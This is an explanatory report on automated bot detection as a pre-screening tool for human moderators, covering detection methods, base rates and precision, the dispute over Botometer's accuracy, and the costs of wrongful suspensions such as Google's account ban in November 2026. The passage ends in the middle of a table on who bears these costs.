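# Automated bot detection as a pre-screening tool for human moderators, and the risks of automatic account suspension

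## What does a bot detector report, and where do human moderators come in?

Bot detection software estimates which accounts on an online platform are run by programs and which by people. Social networks and forums use it against spam, bought followers and political manipulation, and academics use it to measure how much of a debate is automated. A detector uses data about an account to produce a bot score, a number for how bot-like the account is. The platform decides how to act on the score. In pre-screening, it uses high scores to choose which accounts human moderators examine, and the moderators decide what to do about them. The platform can also let a high score trigger a suspension, the temporary or permanent loss of access to the account, before a moderator has reviewed it.

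Here, a bot is an account whose activity comes wholly or mainly from a program. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, also count partly automated accounts, and they prefer automation to intent as the criterion because it is more objective. Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, describes borderline cases called "cyborgs", which are humans assisted by programs or programs assisted by humans, and notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a social bot.

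Automation is also distinct from abuse. Twitter's *Bot or not* (2020) defined a bot simply as an automated account and cited customer-service bots as useful automation. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) sorted 3,389 bots on the discussion site Reddit into 18 types, several of which do moderation or utility work. The list came from sites where users vote on bots, so it probably under-counts covert and malicious ones. Reddit's own moderation bot, AutoModerator, has posted more than 600 million comments. People also run fake accounts by hand. *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* (Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Facebook, lists these alongside automated and hybrid fakes, and points out that they defeat methods that look for automated behaviour.

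A perfect bot detector would flag an airline's labelled service bot, even though the bot is allowed. It would miss a paid troll who types every message under a false name, because that account is against the rules but not automated.

### What goes into a score

*BotPercent* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a paper on estimating the share of bots in Twitter communities, divides detectors into three kinds by their input. Feature-based detectors use facts about the account, such as its age, the ratio of accounts followed to followers, or the gaps between posts. Text-based detectors run the profile description and recent posts through a language model. Graph-based detectors use the network of who follows whom to build a description of each account from the accounts around it. Bot operators counter at least the first two kinds by changing the features they know about and diluting their own messages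 with text copied from real users.

Bots also differ in the traces they leave. In *Social Bots*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024) give examples from Botometer, a public detector they built for Twitter. Old-fashioned spambots stood out by their use of adjectives, because they were advertising, while fake followers stood out by how many accounts they followed. Some newer detectors look for coordinated behaviour across groups of accounts instead of judging each account separately. Cresci thinks these do better against sophisticated bots, but they can mistake a tightly organised group of human fans or activists for bots.

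Bots have become harder to detect from their text since language models learned to write like people. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, then trained classifiers to tell the imitations from the originals. Their best classifier scored 0.97 on unseen posts of the same sort, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On single posts from a separate collection built around AI-driven Twitter bots, it scored 0.71. That is an improvement on existing detectors, which scored between 0.54 and 0.62 on the same collection, but the fall from 0.97 shows that a vendor's accuracy figure may not hold on different data. Cresci and colleagues explain that such falls are common because developers can only train on bots that someone has already caught,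 and the bots still at large may not share their quirks.

All of this concerns data available to outsiders, who have had less of it since Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023. Platforms hold much more, including data on logins, devices and internet addresses. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) shows what a company could already do with such data. It describes a Facebook system, DEC, that had been in use for more than two years. DEC detected abusive accounts (fake, hijacked, spamming or scamming) rather than bots specifically, though much of its work was detecting mass-produced fakes.

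DEC computed more than 20,000 features per account, and almost none of them described the account by itself. Typical features were the average age of the account's friends and the number of accounts that had logged in from the same device. The engineers chose such features because a spammer can control how many friend requests he sends but not how many his friends send. They also wanted to avoid flagging real people by mistake. When they let an experimental spam model use whether an account had posted a link, the model relied on that feature so heavily that it marked almost everyone who posted links as abusive.

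DEC's training had two stages. A neural network first learned from over 30 million rough labels, which came from user reports and simple rules, and reduced the features to 32 numbers. A second model then learned from those numbers and about 240,000 labels assigned by human specialists. In a month of live use, at least 97% of the accounts that DEC classed as abusive were abusive by the specialists' judgement. An estimated 3.8% of Facebook accounts were abusive during that time, and without DEC the figure would have been 5.2%.

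### One account, from score to appeal

Marta is a fictional retired bus driver who joined a social network nine days ago. She accepted the username the network suggested, her first name and eight digits, and left the photo blank. Since then she has reposted about 200 messages a day about her football club.

All of that can push her score up. In an interview Twitter published in 2021, its head of site integrity, Yoel Roth, admitted that the company's name generator produced usernames that people took for bots. He also said that when his staff looked into accounts with hundreds of likes a day, they often found enthusiastic real people. Marta's short history can also count against her. Tan and colleagues warn that BotPercent is more likely to mark users with little history as bots.

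The detector gives Marta's account a score of 0.83. The platform's threshold, the score above which it takes a given action, is 0.7, and the action here is a flag. A flag marks an account as deserving attention and puts it in a queue, but changes nothing for Marta yet. Some hours later a moderator opens the case, sees her arguing with a neighbour about a penalty, and closes it. A less favourable review could have ended in a suspension or a challenge, which is a test she must pass to continue, such as entering a code sent by text message. She would then have received a notice with the reason and could have appealed to have someone review the decision.

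If the platform instead lets software suspend every account that scores above 0.8, Marta loses her account immediately, even though the detector and her score are the same. No person considers whether she is a bot until someone reads her appeal, if she files one. Her account is a false positive in both cases, meaning that the detector marks a person's account as a bot. The second case is also a wrongful suspension, because she loses her account without having broken the rule in question.

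Real systems mix the two orders. At Facebook, DEC acted on accounts automatically, and their owners could then complete a challenge or ask for human review. Specialists also reviewed a sample of suspicious accounts before any appeal, and Facebook added their decisions and the outcomes of appeals to the training data. At Twitter in 2021, software challenged between 5 and 10 million accounts a week, while a team of investigators handled the complicated cases, working out whether an account was automated, run by someone paid to behave like a bot, or run by someone who merely resembled one.

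### Counting the mistakes

Suppose that a platform checks 100 accounts and later learns the truth about all of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| People | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of bots among the accounts checked, is 20%. The detector flagged 16 of the 20 bots, so its recall is 80%. It also flagged 8 of the 80 people, so its false positive rate is 10%. Of the 24 flagged accounts, 16 are bots, so its precision is 67%.

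People often confuse the last two measures, and a company can report whichever sounds better. "We flag only one person in ten" and "a third of our flags are wrong" can describe the same eight wrongly flagged people. Precision describes what a moderator sees in the queue, and it falls as bots get rarer, even when the detector stays the same.

A detector is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the accounts scoring 0.8 are bots. If all 24 flagged accounts in the table had scored about 0.9, a calibrated detector would have had 21 or 22 bots among them. Only 16 were bots, so this detector's scores would be too high. Marta's score of 0.83 can't be read as an 83% chance that the account is a bot until somebody has checked the detector's scores against real outcomes.

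Many Botometer users misread its score as the probability that an account was a bot. The early versions passed over 1,000 features to a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, and the score was the fraction of trees that classified the account as a bot. Yang and colleagues changed the display to a scale from zero to five, and from the third version on they also supplied calibrated scores. Even the calibrated scores reflected the mix of bots and people in the training data, so the team added another figure that combined the score with an assumption that 15% of accounts are bots. They advise researchers to avoid arbitrary score thresholds where possible, because one account may mix automated and manual behaviour.

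BotPercent needed calibration for a different purpose, because it combines eight models and an overconfident one can count for too much in the sum. Two of the models use features, two use text and four use the network. Tan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to each model, dividing its raw output by a single number, the temperature, before turning it into a probability. They chose the temperature that fit best on accounts held back from training. A temperature of 2, for instance, shrinks a score of 0.95 to 0.81 but leaves 0.5 and the order of accounts unchanged.

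Across ten Twitter communities, the full system overestimated the share of bots by 3.9 percentage points, compared with 23.8 without calibration. But it still classified only 73% of individual accounts correctly. The estimated share was more accurate because people mistaken for bots and bots mistaken for people mostly cancel out in a percentage. These errors don't cancel out when the aim is to judge a single account, as in Marta's case.

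### Prescreening tool or decision maker

Given that 73%, it makes sense that Tan and colleagues describe BotPercent in their ethics statement as "a large-scale prescreening tool and not as an ultimate decision maker". They call all automatic bot detectors imperfect proxies and want platforms to use them together with human moderators when monitoring or suspending accounts. Their system, they add, may inherit social biases from the language models and network models inside it. They don't oppose suspending bots, but they want a person involved before a score leads to a suspension. Trokhymovych and colleagues likewise say that their own detector should not ban accounts automatically and that a human should review each case before any punishment.

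These academics don't have to run a platform, and the people who do have a serious objection, which is that there are too many accounts for moderators to review each one. Kahn (2020), in *Meet the A.I. that helped Facebook remove billions of fake accounts*, reported that Facebook blocked some 1.7 billion accounts in the third quarter of 2019, or about 18 million a day. A moderator who spent two minutes on each account would get through 240 in an eight-hour shift without breaks, so reviewing them all would have taken roughly 77,000 moderators on duty every day.

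Speed matters too. According to slides that Xu and colleagues presented, Facebook took down 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration and before they could become active. If those accounts had waited a few hours for review, they could have been active during that time.

Kahn describes contract workers at Facebook who were often badly paid and whose mental health suffered from constant exposure to disturbing material. DEC cut the effort Facebook needed to review abusive accounts by 15 to 20%. *Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sensitive Topics* (2024) summarises interviews with 16 Reddit moderators, which found that AutoModerator took over menial tasks and spared people some of the emotional strain. It also created new work, because the few moderators with the skills had to keep updating its rules, and they couldn't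 always tell why it had acted.

The billions support automatic suspension only for some kinds of account, though. Most of the accounts in the 2020 figure were minutes old and had next to no friends, messages or history to lose, so the case for letting software act alone on them is very strong. It is much weaker for an account that somebody has used for ten years, and such accounts are few enough that people could review a good part of them.

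High volume is another reason not to act automatically. Kozlov and colleagues, who were engineers at Facebook, calculated that on a platform with billions of users, even a detector with 99% precision would wrongly mark hundreds of thousands of people every day. The 2019 figures roughly support this, since 1% of 18 million is 180,000. They concluded that with that many mistakes, a platform can't simply disable every account it detects. It needs a response that real users can recover from, and they favoured challenges.

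Suspensions based on a score are also hard to explain. Xu and colleagues concede that the neural network in DEC, which replaces 20,000 features with 32 numbers, makes it hard to understand why the system classed a particular account as abusive. A moderator who has read Marta's posts can tell her what looked wrong, but a suspension notice based only on the score can tell her little more than that the score was high.

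## How many of the flagged accounts belong to people?

The share of flagged accounts that belong to people depends on how rare bots are as well as how accurate the detector is. On a platform with one million accounts, of which 2% are bots, a detector with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate would flag 18,000 of the 20,000 bots. It would also flag 2% of the 980,000 people, which is 19,600. Of the 37,600 flagged accounts, 48% would be bots (the detector's precision) and 52% would belong to people, even though the detector wrongly flags only 2% of people.

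To do this for any platform, write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Flagged bots make up b × r of all accounts and flagged people make up (1 − b) × f, so

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The calculation is often easier in odds. The ratio of flagged bots to flagged people is b / (1 − b) multiplied by r / f. In the example, there are 49 people for every bot, and the detector is 45 times as likely to flag a bot as a person. The ratio is therefore 45 to 49, so about 48% of flagged accounts are bots.

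Better recall would hardly help. A detector that caught every bot would still have a precision of only 51%, because the 19,600 people would still be in the queue. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% leaves 980 flagged people and raises precision to about 95%. Rates that low are possible. The formula implies that Facebook's DEC, with its precision of at least 97%, wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of legitimate accounts, though it had data that no outsider has.

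The next table keeps the detector the same (90% recall, 2% false positive rate) and changes only the share of bots.

| Share of bots among accounts checked | Precision | People per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 22 |
| 15% | 89% | 112 |
| 2% | 48% | 521 |
| 0.5% | 18% | 816 |

The same correction applies to a single score. Suppose Marta's 0.83 came from a detector calibrated on data that was half bots. In that data, 83% of accounts with her score were bots, or odds of about 4.9 to 1. On a platform where 2% of accounts are bots, those odds shrink by a factor of 49, and the chance that her account is a bot is about 9%.

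A precision of 48% is still very useful to moderators. If they opened 37,600 accounts at random, they would find about 750 bots, compared with 18,000 in the flagged queue of the same size. If the platform suspended the whole queue instead, it would suspend 19,600 people.

### Benchmarks with too many bots

Researchers usually test detectors on a benchmark, a fixed collection of accounts already labelled as bots or people. Bots tend to be much more common in these collections than on a real platform. On a benchmark that was half bots, the detector in the table would have a precision of 98% instead of 48%.

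AUC ("area under the curve"), the most popular summary score, doesn't show how many of the flagged accounts belong to people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person, so it doesn't depend on how many of each there are. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) demonstrated this with Botometer scores in *The false positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*. When they resampled their accounts so that 15% were bots, the AUC stayed at 0.85, but a similar summary built from precision and recall fell from 0.77 to 0.50.

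A benchmark can also have more bots than people, which makes even a poor detector look good. Zhao and Qi (2026), in *MAG-Bot*, tested detectors on 585 Twitter accounts, of which 421 (72%) were bots. Their own system, MAG-Bot, uses three copies of a language model to examine an account's behaviour, writing and self-presentation, and a fourth to classify the account from their reports. It had a precision of 78% and classified 70% of accounts correctly. Calling every account a bot would have scored 72% on both measures, but Zhao and Qi didn't include that rule in their comparison. Their simplest baseline called every account human, because most of their training accounts were, and it was right 28% of the time.

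The published precision and recall imply that MAG-Bot flagged about 100 of the 164 people in the test, or roughly 60%. Two more accurate conventional classifiers flagged 141 and 156 of them. On a platform where 2% of accounts are bots, fewer than 3% of MAG-Bot's flags would be correct. A platform can learn almost nothing from MAG-Bot's headline figures about how many customers the system would wrongly accuse. Zhao and Qi present it as a way to let people inspect the evidence for a decision, not as the best classifier, and they list tighter control of false positives as future work.

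Benchmark results also depend on which people are included. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) attributes inflated results to random sampling and proposes adding "active-benign" users, who post as often as bots but show no signs of coordination. A randomly chosen person may post twice a week and be easy to tell from a busy bot. Someone like Marta, who reposts 200 times a day, is a much better test. The paper also recommends training detectors on data from past elections and testing them on current discussions, or training on X (formerly Twitter) and testing on Mastodon, a smaller network.

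The labels used to train bot detectors can also be inconsistent. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on one collection of labelled Twitter accounts at a time and tested them on the others. Many did badly, and some had an AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The team took this as a sign that some collections contradict each other. When they built a simplified version of Botometer, they got the best results by leaving out three of the eight available collections.

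### The dispute over Botometer

Outsiders have examined Botometer more closely than any other detector because anyone could use it and many researchers did. They used it mainly to estimate how much of a debate came from bots, and no platform had to suspend anyone over the results. But the dispute over Botometer is about whether the accounts it flagged were really bots, which a moderator also has to ask.

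Rauchfleisch and Kaiser picked accounts that should have been easy to classify. They used members of the German parliament and the US Congress as the people, and mostly self-declared bots, including 27 in German, as the bots. They added a labelled collection that Botometer's developers had used to train it. They requested a score for each account every night for three months in 2019 and got usable scores for 4,134 accounts.

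With 15% of accounts assumed to be bots and a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study had used and which is strict for the field, precision was 59% and recall only 20%. When the sample combined the German politicians with the mostly English-language bots, precision was 24% and recall 10%. Precision was that low even though only 5 to 6% of the politicians were wrongly flagged, because people far outnumber bots when bots are 15% of accounts.

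The scores also changed over the three months, and 7.4% of the German politicians and 27.2% of the self-declared bots had scores on both sides of the threshold during that time. A platform that rescored everyone daily and suspended an account the first time it crossed the threshold would therefore suspend more people than a single day's test suggests.

The developers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. That is a fair objection in principle, since politicians have staff and scheduling software. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser rechecked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had misclassified and found one possible case, a politician whose Facebook posts also went out automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted.

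Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, thought that tests on known accounts were too artificial and that someone should examine the accounts that published studies had counted as bots. Most researchers they asked wouldn't share their lists, so they repeated a study that had found that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German political parties were bots. Using the same threshold 20 months later, they got 51.8%. The main reason is probably that Botometer's developers had released a new version in the meantime, which illustrates why a threshold chosen for one version shouldn't be used with the next.

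A manual check of 109 of the 270,572 flagged followers found no bots. The sample consisted of every 2,500th account on a sorted list, and the check covered each account's tweets, the timing of its posts and the apps that had sent them.

In another study, of tweets about vaccines, the researchers did share their list of 197,971 supposed bots. Gallwitz and Kreil drew 132 accounts from it in a similar way, but 11 no longer existed. They judged that 116 of the remaining 121 belonged to people or organisations and showed no automation. The other five used some automation, for instance to post job openings or articles about pit bulls, but none was spreading vaccine misinformation.

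By the definition of a bot used here, that is a precision of at most 4%. Any bots that Twitter had since removed would be among the 11 missing accounts, and if all 11 were bots, precision would be 12%. Gallwitz and Kreil also knew that Botometer had flagged every account they opened, and both had argued publicly for years that the bot threat was largely a myth. A blind check that mixed flagged and unflagged accounts would have been more convincing. But many of the 116 were people with names, employers and photographs that the pair could trace, such as a paediatric nurse practitioner in New York and a former director at the World Health Organization, and bias is unlikely to explain why they judged those accounts to be human.

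Two other research teams, whose work Gallwitz and Kreil summarise, got similar results when they checked Botometer by hand. One team checked 500 random accounts from a debate about masks and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29 of the accounts. The other checked 68 flagged accounts and found that one was automated.

Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that using such a tool to measure the share of bots is circular, because the best threshold depends on how common bots are. Researchers who pick a threshold have therefore already assumed an answer. They note that the 15% estimate came from an early version of Botometer, and that nobody had verified those classifications by hand. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's calculation is weaker because it relies on this estimate, but a lower share of bots would strengthen their point. If 2% of accounts were bots instead of 15%, the 59% precision they calculated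 would drop to about 14%.

In *Botometer 101* (2022), a guide for social scientists, the Botometer team accused critics of cherry-picking and reported an AUC of 0.99 on accounts like those in the training data. The accusation fits some of the evidence, such as Joe Biden's presidential account scoring 3.8 out of 5 in May 2022, which Gallwitz and Kreil emphasized. Any detector that has scored millions of accounts will have some embarrassing examples. But the accusation doesn't fit the samples of 109 and 121 accounts, which were selected by a fixed rule. The AUC of 0.99 also doesn't address the critics' complaints about unfamiliar accounts and rare bots.

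Yang and colleagues say the best solution for accounts unlike the training data is to label a batch of bots and people from the setting being studied and train a classifier on them. They advise researchers who can't do that to compare the whole distribution of scores between two groups, or to repeat their analysis with several thresholds. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agree about labelling but reject comparing distributions. In their data, groups made up entirely of people had visibly different distributions, so a difference between two groups may reflect language or activity rather than bots.

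The critics make the stronger case that a Botometer flag in those studies was poor evidence that an account was a bot. But Gallwitz and Kreil go too far when they conclude that the best estimate of the number of bots following German parties is zero. They checked only flagged accounts, and in their own tests Botometer missed many known bots, including 60.7% of those in one public directory. A public tool's precision of 4% also does not apply to the detectors that Facebook or Reddit can run on their own data.

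Botometer's makers at Indiana University replaced the tested version with a new model in September 2020, a month before Rauchfleisch and Kaiser published, according to their notice *Botometer V4* (CNetS, 2020). They added the politicians' and bots' accounts that critics had used to test it to the new model's training data. That was sensible, but it means that nobody can use those accounts for an independent test any more. This may have happened before. Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer misclassified 47% of Congress members in April 2018 and 0.4% in May 2019, and they suspect that the accounts were added to the training data in between. Both of their hand-checked samples predate version 4, so they can't show how much it improved.

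Twitter then ended free access to its data in 2023, which stopped Botometer from scoring accounts live. *Botometer X Python API*, the software documentation from the tool's developers at OSoMe, describes the version released in June 2024 as an archive of scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. Indiana University's catalogue entry, *Botometer Pro Api*, adds that users can still calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves. The archived scores are now based on data at least three years old, and accounts opened since June 2023 aren't included.

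### Which people get flagged

Many of the people whom Botometer flagged as bots had barely posted. More than 20% of the 109 accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil checked had sent a single tweet. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never got a reply. When the pair opened new accounts and tweeted once, Botometer gave those accounts scores close to the maximum. With so little evidence, the scores should have been close to the base rate of bots. Accounts that had been inactive for months or years also scored high, and the developers eventually added a warning about them to the website.

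In a check of 500 accounts in the mask debate, many of those flagged as bots belonged to "hyper-active tweeters" who wrote their own posts and argued with other users.

Harmless automation can also get an account flagged. A local branch of a German party was probably flagged because it used a button to share its Facebook and Instagram posts on Twitter. Six people in the sample had let a mobile game tweet their progress, often in return for in-game currency. People still run these accounts, but some of their posts look automated.

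Bot detectors also often misclassify organisations and people who post mainly about their work. In tests from May 2019, Botometer classified as bots 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists, 21.9% of UN Women staff and 35.9% of staff at the German news agency dpa. The supposed vaccine bots included a kidney department at the University of Nebraska and the Canadian Academy of the History of Pharmacy. Like many bots, these accounts often post announcements and rarely chat.

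MAG-Bot makes more mistakes on this kind of account because of how Zhao and Qi improved on their initial approach, a single language model that read the whole account. That model missed many bots because it classified accounts with a consistent professional persona as human. So they instructed MAG-Bot's models not to treat a coherent persona as proof of a human, to treat academic, campaigning or community accounts as suspicious if they showed little sign of a personal life, and to count sparse activity and few social connections as weak evidence for a bot. Recall rose from 60% to 83%, but the share of real people it flagged also rose, from 45% to about 60%. Zhao and Qi report extra false positives on institutional accounts and on real people with a narrow focus.

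One of MAG-Bot's reported successes is an account with an academic persona, a location in Tel Aviv and nine collected tweets, most of them polite remarks about papers. The single model classified it as human, while MAG-Bot classified it as a bot, matching the benchmark's label. But a postdoc who uses Twitter only to announce papers would look much the same. A moderator could check a university's staff page, but the models had only the Twitter data.

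Botometer separated US politicians from bots with an AUC of 0.93, but German politicians from the same bots with an AUC of 0.77. The score designed for English did better on the mostly English collection and worse on German politicians and German bots. Language probably accounts for some of the gap, but the German politicians Botometer misclassified were also mostly inactive, and the test can't show how much each factor contributed. In its ethics statement, *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) warns that false positives may fall disproportionately on people who don't speak English and on users of minority dialects, though this warning isn't based on a measurement. It recommends that operators track false positive rates by group where they can.

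Some of these errors start with the people who labelled the training data. Gallwitz and Kreil complain that many of the "bots" used to train Botometer were accounts that laypeople had judged by eye, possibly going by a missing photo, digits in the username or many retweets. Some were labelled bots for joining "follow trains", in which political activists follow each other to gain followers quickly. The biggest group came from a study of spammers in 2009 and 2010 that did not describe the accounts as automated. A detector trained on such labels repeats the labellers' prejudices, and will score well on a benchmark labelled by the same sort of people.

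Fluent bots make it harder to avoid flagging people who post little. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports that leading detectors perform markedly worse against bots that run on language models. Bots that adapt to avoid detection, like those in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026), make old test results even less reliable.

One response is to rely less on what an account writes and more on its history. In tests on 2,432 accounts, *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* found that history features remained effective even after the bots' tweets had been rewritten to sound human, which should help recall. But newcomers and people who mostly read also have little history, and they were already among those Botometer flagged most readily. A platform that makes this switch should measure its false positive rate on new and quiet accounts separately,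 because an average over all users could hide a large increase among them.

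## What does a wrongful suspension cost, and what does a missed bot cost?

A person who is wrongly suspended loses whatever they used the account for. A missed bot can go on spamming, defrauding or misleading people until someone catches it. Both kinds of harm vary so much between accounts that two detectors with identical error rates can lead to very different amounts of harm.

### The Google suspension of November 2026

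On 28 November 2026, Noah Dunnagan, a software engineer at Railway, posted a screenshot on X showing that Google had disabled his secondary Google account. He had created it a few years earlier and left it inactive for a long time. According to *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026), Google notified him that it suspected somebody had created or used the account alongside several others to break its policies, and that a computer program or bot might have created it. Google would consider deleting the account from 24 October 2027 unless Dunnagan got the suspension lifted.

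Dunnagan had been trying to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding app. According to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026), he said that the app wouldn't let him use its models until he completed an identity check, and that his ban as a possible bot came while he was trying to complete it.

Millions of people saw the post, and many developers concluded that using Google's AI tools could make them lose their email. Google restored the account within a day. Dunnagan said that activating a trial after a long silence had set off Google's fraud detection. On 30 November Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and denied that it was related to AI use. It said that its automated systems look for signs of hijacking or abuse and in rare cases produce false positives. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also blamed "automated account security signals", as IANS reported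 in *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026). The company promised to let more people lift a suspension themselves with a code sent by text message.

Google's explanation doesn't fit the notice very well. Sudden activity on a dormant account is a fair reason to suspect a hijacker, but that would make the owner the victim, and Google treated the owner as the suspect in its notice. The phrase "hijacking or abuse" is broad enough to cover both cases. The difference matters to someone writing an appeal, because proving that nobody stole the account doesn't refute the charge that a program created it.

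Dunnagan lost little, since this was a secondary account and he had it back in a day. The case alarmed people because the same mistake would do much more harm to a main account. As Sharma sums up the developers' complaint, if you're banned from Claude or Codex, two rival coding tools, you lose a coding tool, but if you're banned from Google, you can also lose your email, your photos and the password resets for everything else. Someone who can't open her inbox to reset a password may be unable to get back into her electricity account or her employer's payroll site, and Google has no way of knowing that.

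A day is also a poor guide to how long such suspensions last, because Dunnagan had a viral post and the attention of senior people at Google. Sharma points out that most people have only the appeal form. Google did not put a number on "rare" either. An error that hit one account in 100,000 would still lock out 10,000 people for every billion accounts.

### The payments complaint

Another developer, Ed Andersen, complained on X the same weekend that his Google Payments account froze after he tried to pay for fried chicken at a Family Mart with his Android phone. The freeze stopped his income from AdSense, which pays people for showing Google's advertisements, and this in turn got his YouTube channel suspended from the scheme that lets creators earn money from their videos.

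Andersen didn't say he had lost his whole Google account, and nothing in his complaint suggests that Google took him for a bot. But people confused the two stories as they spread. Elon Musk wrote about people who couldn't buy food because Google had randomly suspended their accounts, which neither man had reported.

Dunnagan lost all access to an account he hardly used, while Andersen kept his account but, if his description is accurate, lost a means of payment and two sources of income. Andersen's narrower restriction probably did more financial damage, though Sharma doesn't report how much he lost or how long the restriction lasted.

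A platform can see some of this before it acts, including how old an account is, how much its owner has stored there and whether it earns money. Andersen argued that Google should block individual services and leave the rest of the account alone. Google says it already does this when someone misuses Gemini or Antigravity, first warning the user and then disabling only that service. But the system that flagged Dunnagan disabled the entire account, so how much a wrongly flagged user loses depends partly on which of Google's systems flagged them.

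The incident also hurt Google. The programmer Steve Yegge said it would be months before he considered using a Google model again, and others recommended opening a throwaway account to try Gemini. Such an account is new, nearly empty and one of several belonging to the same person, which is close to what Google's notice had accused Dunnagan of. People who follow that advice to protect their main account may be more likely to have the new one wrongly flagged.

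### Income, contacts, archives and speech

Academic research on what people lose has focused on creators suspended under content rules. Are and Briggs (2023), in *The emotional and financial impact of de-platforming on creators at the margins*, studied Instagram and TikTok creators who had lost their accounts, particularly those who post nudity or sex work, and found both emotional and financial harm. Such creators use one account to keep up their networks, promote their work, express themselves and earn a living, so a suspension interrupts all of these at once.

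These disputes were about content, not automation, but a creator loses the same things whatever the reason for the suspension. A creator who posts nudity knows she is taking a risk and can keep a mailing list or a second account ready, while someone like Marta, the football fan whom a detector mistook for a bot, has no reason to prepare.

*The assemblages of flagging and de-platforming against marginalised content creators* (Are) draws on interviews with people who believed they had lost their accounts because others had maliciously reported them, and who described emotional and financial harm. Users can't see why a platform removed them, so the interviews are better evidence of the removals' effects than of their causes. They also can't show the average loss, because people who were barely troubled by a suspension had little reason to take part. Malicious reports matter for bot detection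 because detectors such as Facebook's DEC learn partly from user reports.

Many users know each other only through a platform, so a suspension also cuts them off from each other. The suspended user can't post a message to say where she has gone, and her contacts may think she simply left.

Google and some of its users disagree about whether suspended users lose their data. Google says that a temporary suspension deletes no emails, photos or files. But TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) mentions users on X who regained their accounts but found files and emails missing. *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*, a TechRadar article reprinted by Ammon News, reports that others on the forum Hacker News wrote of losing decades of data after a ban. Nobody has verified these posts. Even if Google is right, a suspension can lead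 to deletion, because an account disabled for a year may become eligible for it. The owner of a dormant account could easily fail to notice for that long.

The loss of speech affects readers too. If Twitter had suspended the supposed vaccine bots that Gallwitz and Kreil checked, it would have removed health professionals from a debate about health. Suspending someone as a bot also implies that her opinions were not her own, unlike a suspension for something such as bad language.

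### Spam, fraud and manipulation

TechSpot reported in spring 2026 that automated accounts on Reddit had spread misinformation, reposted links, promoted products and run research experiments on users without their knowledge. Reddit said it was removing about 100,000 bot or spam accounts a day. That figure measures Reddit's workload. It excludes the bots Reddit missed, and an account removed before it could post counts the same as one that had run scams for a year.

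Facebook's estimate of how far DEC lowered the share of abusive accounts is more useful because it includes the accounts that got through. But it still counts only accounts, so it doesn't measure how much money people lost to scams or how many believed a false story.

Fraud against advertisers should be the easiest of these harms to price, because advertisers commonly pay by the view or the click. In November 2026, Rijo reported in *Google bans Videostrong over a backdoor built into 1.3 million TV boxes* that a manufacturer had sold fraudsters access to its customers' TV boxes, which then faked advertisement views. Like bought followers on a social network, the boxes passed off automated activity as an audience, although they were devices rather than accounts. If each of the 1.3 million boxes faked ten views a day at $10 per thousand views (invented but modest rates), advertisers would lose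 $130,000 a day.

Manipulation is much harder to price, and the closure of Digg shows why. Digg, a site where users share links and vote on them, was very popular in the years after its 2004 launch and then faded. Its founder, Kevin Rose, and the Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought it back in 2025 and opened a public test version in January 2026. According to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*, they knew that fake activity would be a problem and planned to fight it with AI and several kinds of verification.

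On 13 March 2026 Digg shut its site down and laid off much of its team. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, explained the decision in *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026). Spammers had noticed immediately that Digg links still carried weight in Google's search rankings, and within hours the staff were dealing with AI agents and automated accounts on a scale they hadn't expected. They banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both their own tools and outside vendors, but "None of it was enough", Mezzell wrote. He said a community platform has lost its foundation once nobody can trust the votes and comments.

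On a site that ranks links by votes, a few hundred bots voting together in the first minutes can put a link in front of people who never encounter a bot. The damage isn't proportional to the number of bots, because a site can tolerate some fake votes, but at some point users stop trusting the rankings and the genuine votes lose their value too.

Still, missed bots explain only part of Digg's failure. In the same letter, Mezzell wrote that the company had underestimated how attached people are to their existing communities, and that offering an alternative to the established sites was a race it was "never going to win". Reuters also reported both the bots and the failure to find a market as causes. A struggling company has some reason to emphasise the external cause. Mezzell gave no estimate of how many votes were fake, or of how many of the banned accounts belonged to people. Digg's case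 is good evidence that bots can seriously damage a young platform, but it doesn't show how much harm a single missed bot does.

A platform also gets more chances to correct a missed bot than a wrongful suspension. The bot keeps posting, so the detector can score it again later with more data. A suspended person produces no new activity, so the platform learns nothing more about her unless she appeals. Suspending a real bot may not achieve much if its operator can open another account the same afternoon. These points favour waiting in doubtful cases, although a bot left active can scam people in the meantime, and removing it later doesn't return their money.

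### Who bears the costs

Most of the available numbers count accounts or devices. For the harm itself there is little beyond people's own descriptions.

| Cost | Who bears most of it | Measured | Only described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost income | The suspended user | | By creators in Are and Briggs, and by Andersen |
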